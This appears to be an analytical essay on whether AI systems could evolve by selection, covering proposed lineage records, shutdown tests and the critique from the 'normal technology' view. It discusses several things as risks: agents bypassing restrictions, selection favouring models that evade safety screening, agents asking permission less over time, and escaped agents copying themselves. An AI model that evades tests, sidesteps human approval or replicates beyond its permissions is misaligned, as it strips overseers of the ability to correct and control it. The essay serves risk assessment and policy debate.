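Every known transition of this kind has reduced the independence of the parts. Rainey points out in the 2026 paper that nothing in evolutionary theory implies that the partner that started a merger will control it. In the merger that produced complex cells, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the bacterium lost most of its genes. Selection on human–AI pairs would favour whichever arrangement left the most descendant pairs, regardless of which partner invented the other.

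Hochberg is more relaxed. He told the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many transitions that cost the parts their autonomy led to more complex and stable organisms. This is true of the organisms, but it gives little reassurance about the parts. A healthy human body kills billions of its own cells every day. Unlike cells, people have wishes that can be frustrated, and a society could be stable and complex while treating its members badly.

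Part of the difficulty is that "autonomy" has two meanings here. Biologists say a cell loses autonomy when it can no longer reproduce independently, while people usually use the word to mean the freedom to run their own lives. Someone could keep that freedom while passing an AI assistant on to their children, or lose it to an employer's AI system without merging with it. Shi (2026) makes a related distinction in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asking what more a human–AI combination would need to be a single thinking individual. Even if a person and an AI formed one unit of selection, the person might still disagree with the AI.

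The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) says Rainey and Hochberg want humans and AI to integrate cooperatively while preserving human agency. Those aims are compatible up to a point, but past transitions suggest that complete integration would sacrifice the independence of at least one partner. Rainey's scaffold, a law requiring every parent to pass on an AI assistant, would limit people's freedom centuries before selection had much effect. He also worries that a political party or religious group could require its followers to use only AI trained to support its goals. That could happen within a few years, even if followers and their assistants never evolved as one unit.

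## What an evolutionary evaluation would measure

Every version of the evolutionary argument depends on facts that hardly anyone records, such as which AI variants people keep, what those variants inherit and how many times each is copied. Most evaluations measure what a single model can do. In a July 2026 letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to assess whether an AI deployment could become a lineage.

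They think a company could comply with current rules while its system turned into a population of agents that persist, change and compete. Frameworks such as the European Union's AI Act concentrate on what a system is for, how capable it is, and how people supervise and monitor it.

### Five properties and a set of records

The assessment covers the whole system, including the software around the model. It looks for five properties:

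- **Replication:** the system can start new instances of itself.
- **Heritable persistence:** prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies last and can pass to later instances.
- **Variation:** something alters those parts, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging.
- **Selection pressure:** rewards, benchmarks, user engagement, sales, survival or evasion favour some variants over others.
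- **Access:** the system can reach browsers, command lines, cloud computers, robots or an institution's procedures.

Heritable persistence, variation and selection pressure are close to Lewontin's conditions. Evolution doesn't require the other two properties, self-replication and access to the outside world, because people can do the copying, but they affect how easily a population could move from the breeder scenario to the ecosystem scenario. Rana and Singh don't explain how to combine the five properties. If regulators acted only on systems with all five, they would overlook the families of fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, which evolve through human copying. If Lewontin's three conditions were enough, regulators would have to examine nearly every AI product that has versions and customers.

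Developers of high-impact agents would also have to keep lineage records covering system prompts, memories, tools, adapters, merges, deployment settings and reward models (programs that score a model's answers during training). To be released, an agent would have to run in an isolated environment and not acquire cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision. Release would also require that each variant carry a digital signature the developer can revoke, that someone independent log high-risk actions, and that the agent pass shutdown tests, fixed in advance, that check whether it still accepts correction in unfamiliar circumstances.

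Rana and Singh call these conditions thresholds, but none of them includes a number. The shutdown tests need one most. If an agent accepts shutdown in all of 1,000 independent trials, its true refusal rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Someone has to decide whether that is low enough for an agent with millions of copies.

Medical regulation offers a more detailed model. *AEGIS*, a scheme for medical AI that changes after approval, assigns each new version to approval, conditional approval, clinical review or rejection. It compares every version with an absolute minimum and with a fixed reference. In a trial on sepsis, the seventh version went to clinical review because it had fallen below the reference. Keeping the reference fixed prevents a slow decline. If each version only had to come within 1% of its predecessor, performance could fall by 18% over twenty versions.

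Revoking a variant may be harder than rejecting it. *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* warns that hospital record systems may depend on the current version, and that suddenly returning to an old one can create new risks if clinicians have adapted to the update. With an open-weight model, the developer can't recall the copies that people have downloaded.

Rana and Singh's proposal also lacks a rule about selection. The abstract of *Evolvable AI*, which The Living Library reproduces, recommends controlling replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and reshaping selection so that it disfavours deception and loss of control. Rana and Singh turn only the first two recommendations into release conditions and records. A company could therefore meet every condition and still choose its next agent by how much users liked it in a short trial. Harris's advice to allocate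 computing power by objective criteria would address the omission, as would some of Hendrycks's counter-measures.

### A chatbot and a self-revising agent

The five properties distinguish an ordinary chatbot from a long-running agent that rewrites its own memory and tools, such as Continual Harness. It can also revise the subagents it delegates work to, and combine these revisions with updates to the model during a single run.

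| Property | Ordinary chatbot | Self-revising agent |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | The company's servers start every instance | It may start helpers; full copies depend on its permissions |
| Heritable persistence | Saved memories stay with one user; developers carry other traits into later versions | Notes and tools last through the run, and pass on if a new agent receives them |
| Variation | Developers retrain the model | The agent makes its own changes |
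| Selection pressure | Ratings, subscriptions and benchmarks | Success at the task, and owners' choices of which agents to copy |
| Access | Often limited to searching the web | Often a command line, files and online accounts |

The chatbot is under strong selection, but the company controls every step from one generation to the next, so assessors would learn most by examining how the company decides what to release. With the agent, they would first need to know what a new agent receives when it starts. Suppose an agent has written 40 tools and launches a helper. The helper inherits all 40 if it gets a copy of the tool folder, and none if it starts from factory settings. An administrator could switch between the two by changing one setting, and no test of the underlying model would detect the difference.

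*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that most autonomous self-improvement loops soon level off, so an assessor who finds one should check whether useful changes are still accumulating after many rounds. Selection can continue after ability stops rising, as it did with Tierra's parasites.

### Which properties assessors can measure

Access is the easiest property to document, because administrators can list an agent's permissions. The list may understate what the agent can reach, since a capable agent might bypass its restrictions. Researchers can test replication by asking an agent to copy itself inside an isolated network and counting its successes. But nobody has measured how fast the copies would spread on defended networks.

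Software can list every difference between two agents' files, but such a list is a poor measure of variation because small edits can have large effects. There is also no agreed measure of how differently two agents behave.

Assessors could measure heritable persistence as biologists do, by comparing parents with offspring on the same trait. Suppose agents that take risks 10 percentage points more often than average have offspring that do so 6 points more often than average. The heritability of risk-taking is then about 0.6, provided a shared environment doesn't explain the resemblance. The calculation is simple, but researchers have not agreed on which traits to measure or which tasks would reveal them.

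Selection pressure is the hardest to measure from outside. An auditor needs to know how many copies each variant left and whether the trait in question was the reason. Rana and Singh's list of records doesn't explicitly include the number of copies. Without that number, an auditor could trace an agent's ancestry but couldn't calculate the selection term in the Price equation.

### What tests of one model miss

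In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry, though a sceptic, agrees with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that the debate about AI risk focuses too narrowly on the "somewhat arbitrary threshold of human-level intelligence".

An invented example shows what testing one model at a time can miss. A company sells three versions of an office agent that differ in how often they ask permission before taking a risky step. Customers can see which version finishes first, but not what risks each one takes.

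| Version | Share of running copies | Asks permission | Copies next month per copy now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50% | 90% of the time | 1.0 |
| Medium | 30% | 70% of the time | 1.2 |
| Hasty | 20% | 50% of the time | 1.5 |

The agents ask permission 76% of the time, weighted by the number of copies. A month later the figure is 73%, and after a year it is 53% if growth continues at the same rates. No version has changed, so each would get the same score if the company tested it again. The customers only wanted their work done sooner, and nobody decided to make office agents less careful. The company could detect the trend with little effort by weighting its test results by use and recalculating every month.

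Other effects appear only when many agents interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) points out that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will increasingly interact. The paper lists selection pressures among seven factors that can make groups of agents fail. It recommends studying them in open-ended simulations, then checking how well the simulations match real deployments. Much of what the paper describes doesn't require evolution. Agents could collude to raise prices, for instance, even if they were all identical. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files around the time of the Hugging Face break-in. That is a good reason to test agents in groups, but it isn't evidence that selection had shaped them.

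An evolutionary evaluation would also check whether screening models with a safety test favors variants that evade it. A company could do this with two unrelated tests for the same problem, using one to discard models and the other only to measure them. Suppose both tests initially flag 10% of candidates, but after several generations the screening test flags 0.1% and the reserved test still flags 4%. The screening results alone would suggest that the problem had almost disappeared, but the gap between the tests suggests that the company has mostly been selecting models that pass the screening test in particular.

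Partial controls can lead to resistance, but some accounts treat this as certain. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports that the PNAS team wants AI reproduction under absolute, centralised human control, on the grounds that AI will evolve to exploit any weakness in a lesser control. But health workers eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone, partly by finding each case and vaccinating the people around it. The virus ran out of people to infect before it evolved resistance to the vaccine.

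### The case against the framing

An economist could explain the office agents without mentioning evolution. Customers can't observe carefulness, so the seller has little reason to provide it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor analyse competition over safety this way in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers once cut corners on safety because other people bore much of the cost of accidents. This ended when regulation made companies bear those costs. This explanation points directly to a remedy, and calling the process natural selection might distract from it.

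Evolutionary theory adds to an analysis of incentives when a trait spreads without any incentive behind it. If the hasty agent also happens to prefer one brand of cloud storage, every copy carries that preference, and the brand gains customers even though nobody had a reason to promote it. Biologists call this hitchhiking. Someone who looked only for incentives would look for a person who benefited from adding the preference and find no one.

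Critics can also complain that evolution explains any outcome after the fact. Whether assistants become more flattering or blunter, someone can claim that users selected for the change. The same reasoning could explain both the release of the GPT-4o update and its withdrawal. Lewontin and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made a similar complaint about biology in 1979, when they accused colleagues of inventing a useful function for every feature of an organism. Evaluators can best guard against this by naming the trait, the population and the expected direction of change beforehand, and by stating what result would count against the prediction.

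Evolutionary language can also make decisions look inevitable. Saying that AI "evolved" to need less supervision makes it easy to forget that a manager removed the approval step. Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI itself determines its future. The mathematics of selection doesn't require that idea. In the earlier example of attention-seeking assistants, retraining reversed the effect of selection, but people who read only that an outcome is "evolutionary" are unlikely to do the calculation that shows this.

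### Normal technology and cultural technology

Narayanan and Kapoor instead treat AI as a "normal" technology like electricity or the internet. It may still transform society, but over decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they benefit from a new invention. Factories needed nearly 40 years to gain much productivity from electricity, since owners first had to redesign the buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI through audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs, and expect much future work to consist of exercising that control.

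Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on competition to produce safety. Among companies developing self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped cause those failures, but with so few companies, money and luck could explain much of the result. They acknowledge that social media turned out differently, because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular feed. They also concede that AI systems that needed human approval for every decision would lose out to less safe ones. They prefer lighter forms of oversight for this reason, which is an evolutionary argument even though they don't call it one.

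*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) objects to treating large models as agents. It groups them with technologies such as print and markets, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number. A language model also condenses a huge body of human text, so someone who asks it for a cover letter draws on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote. *AI as Social Technology*, a follow-up, calls it a category error to see such models as self-motivated agents in the making.

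On this view, the important questions are political ones about who owns the technology and which institutions restrain it. Farrell and colleagues note that print got editors and libel laws, and banking got deposit insurance, only because people worked for them. This is a useful corrective to talk of inevitability. The comparison with libraries is less convincing for an agent that runs for days and rewrites its own tools. Farrell and colleagues allow that future systems might be more like agents, but in March 2025 they considered such systems very far off.

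AI can be described as both a cultural technology and an evolutionary force. Cosma Shalizi, one of the four authors, explained on his blog in April 2025 that a cultural technology changes how culture passes from one mind to another. In the Price equation, this is a change in transmission. Evolution also doesn't require agents with goals, since viruses evolve without any.

The frames conflict more over policy. Narayanan and Kapoor want to avoid concentrating power and see open-source AI as one way to make society more resilient. Farrell and colleagues suggest building "society-like" groups of different models that debate and produce hybrid perspectives. Both ideas would increase variation or copying, which the PNAS team wants to restrict.

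### A prediction that divides the frames

The frames lead to different predictions about human control of AI. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that selection for cognitive ability may erode that control. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that market forces will favour human control, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth using.

Bookkeeping agents would provide a fair test, because clients may not discover a mistake for months. Researchers could record how easily a person can inspect, stop and reverse each agent's work, then track its market share for several years. They would have to compare equally reliable agents, since a more reliable one may need less checking. Continued gains in share by agents that are harder to control would support the evolutionary warning, while a loss of share or a failure to spread would support the normal-technology view.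 Counting only requests for permission would be unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't think people should approve every step.

Farrell and colleagues' emphasis on institutions also suggests comparing countries with different liability laws, though they make no prediction about bookkeeping. Controllable agents should do better in countries where the seller is liable for mistakes. If control declined equally fast regardless of the law, institutions would matter less than Farrell and colleagues think.

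### The dispute over precaution

Such a test would take years, and Müller and colleagues don't want governments to wait. In their reply to Boudry, they appeal to the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. It says that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The declaration refers to environmental degradation, which Müller and colleagues replace with "the potential damage". Their own rule is stricter. Because some experts think AI could lead to the collapse of society, they consider it unacceptable to plan for anything less than the worst outcome that experts take seriously.

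Boudry answers that a precautionary rule that considers only the dangers of acting can increase the total harm, because a society that blocks a technology gives up its benefits. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of premature deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. His other examples include the suspension of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine in Denmark and elsewhere over fears of blood clots, even though, he says, COVID itself caused far more clots.

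His objection is strong against the worst-case rule but much weaker against the declaration, which already requires measures to be cost-effective. Suppose a catastrophe would do 10,000 times as much damage as a safety measure costs. The measure is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.01 percentage points. This test distinguishes between lineage records and a ban on open-weight models, which the worst-case rule can't do. Lineage records are cheap and could easily pass. A ban would cost far more, so its supporters would need to show a much larger reduction in risk.

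The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a longstanding critic of the precautionary principle, allows special caution about catastrophic and irreversible risks, and Boudry accepts this exception. He grants that if the most worried experts are right, even immortality would not justify risking civilisation. He doubts that they are right, partly because expertise in machine learning doesn't include knowing what it takes for something to have goals or interests. This is a poor objection to Müller and Szathmáry, who are biologists. But their own appeal to expertise is also weak, since it rests on their agreement with Hendrycks, whose paper they had read and cited.

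In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that restricting AI models gains little time unless governments keep tightening the restrictions, because open-weight models follow the most capable closed ones within months. They would rather invest in resilience, for example by paying experts to find weaknesses in the computers of hospitals, schools and power grids. They admit that the transition may be rough, as it was when teenagers could bring down major websites.

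Resilience would also help against feral AI, because an escaped agent needs vulnerable computers to copy itself onto. If each copy would otherwise make an average of 1.2 new copies, the population would shrink if defences stopped more than a sixth of the new copies. If each would otherwise make five, defences would have to stop more than four-fifths.
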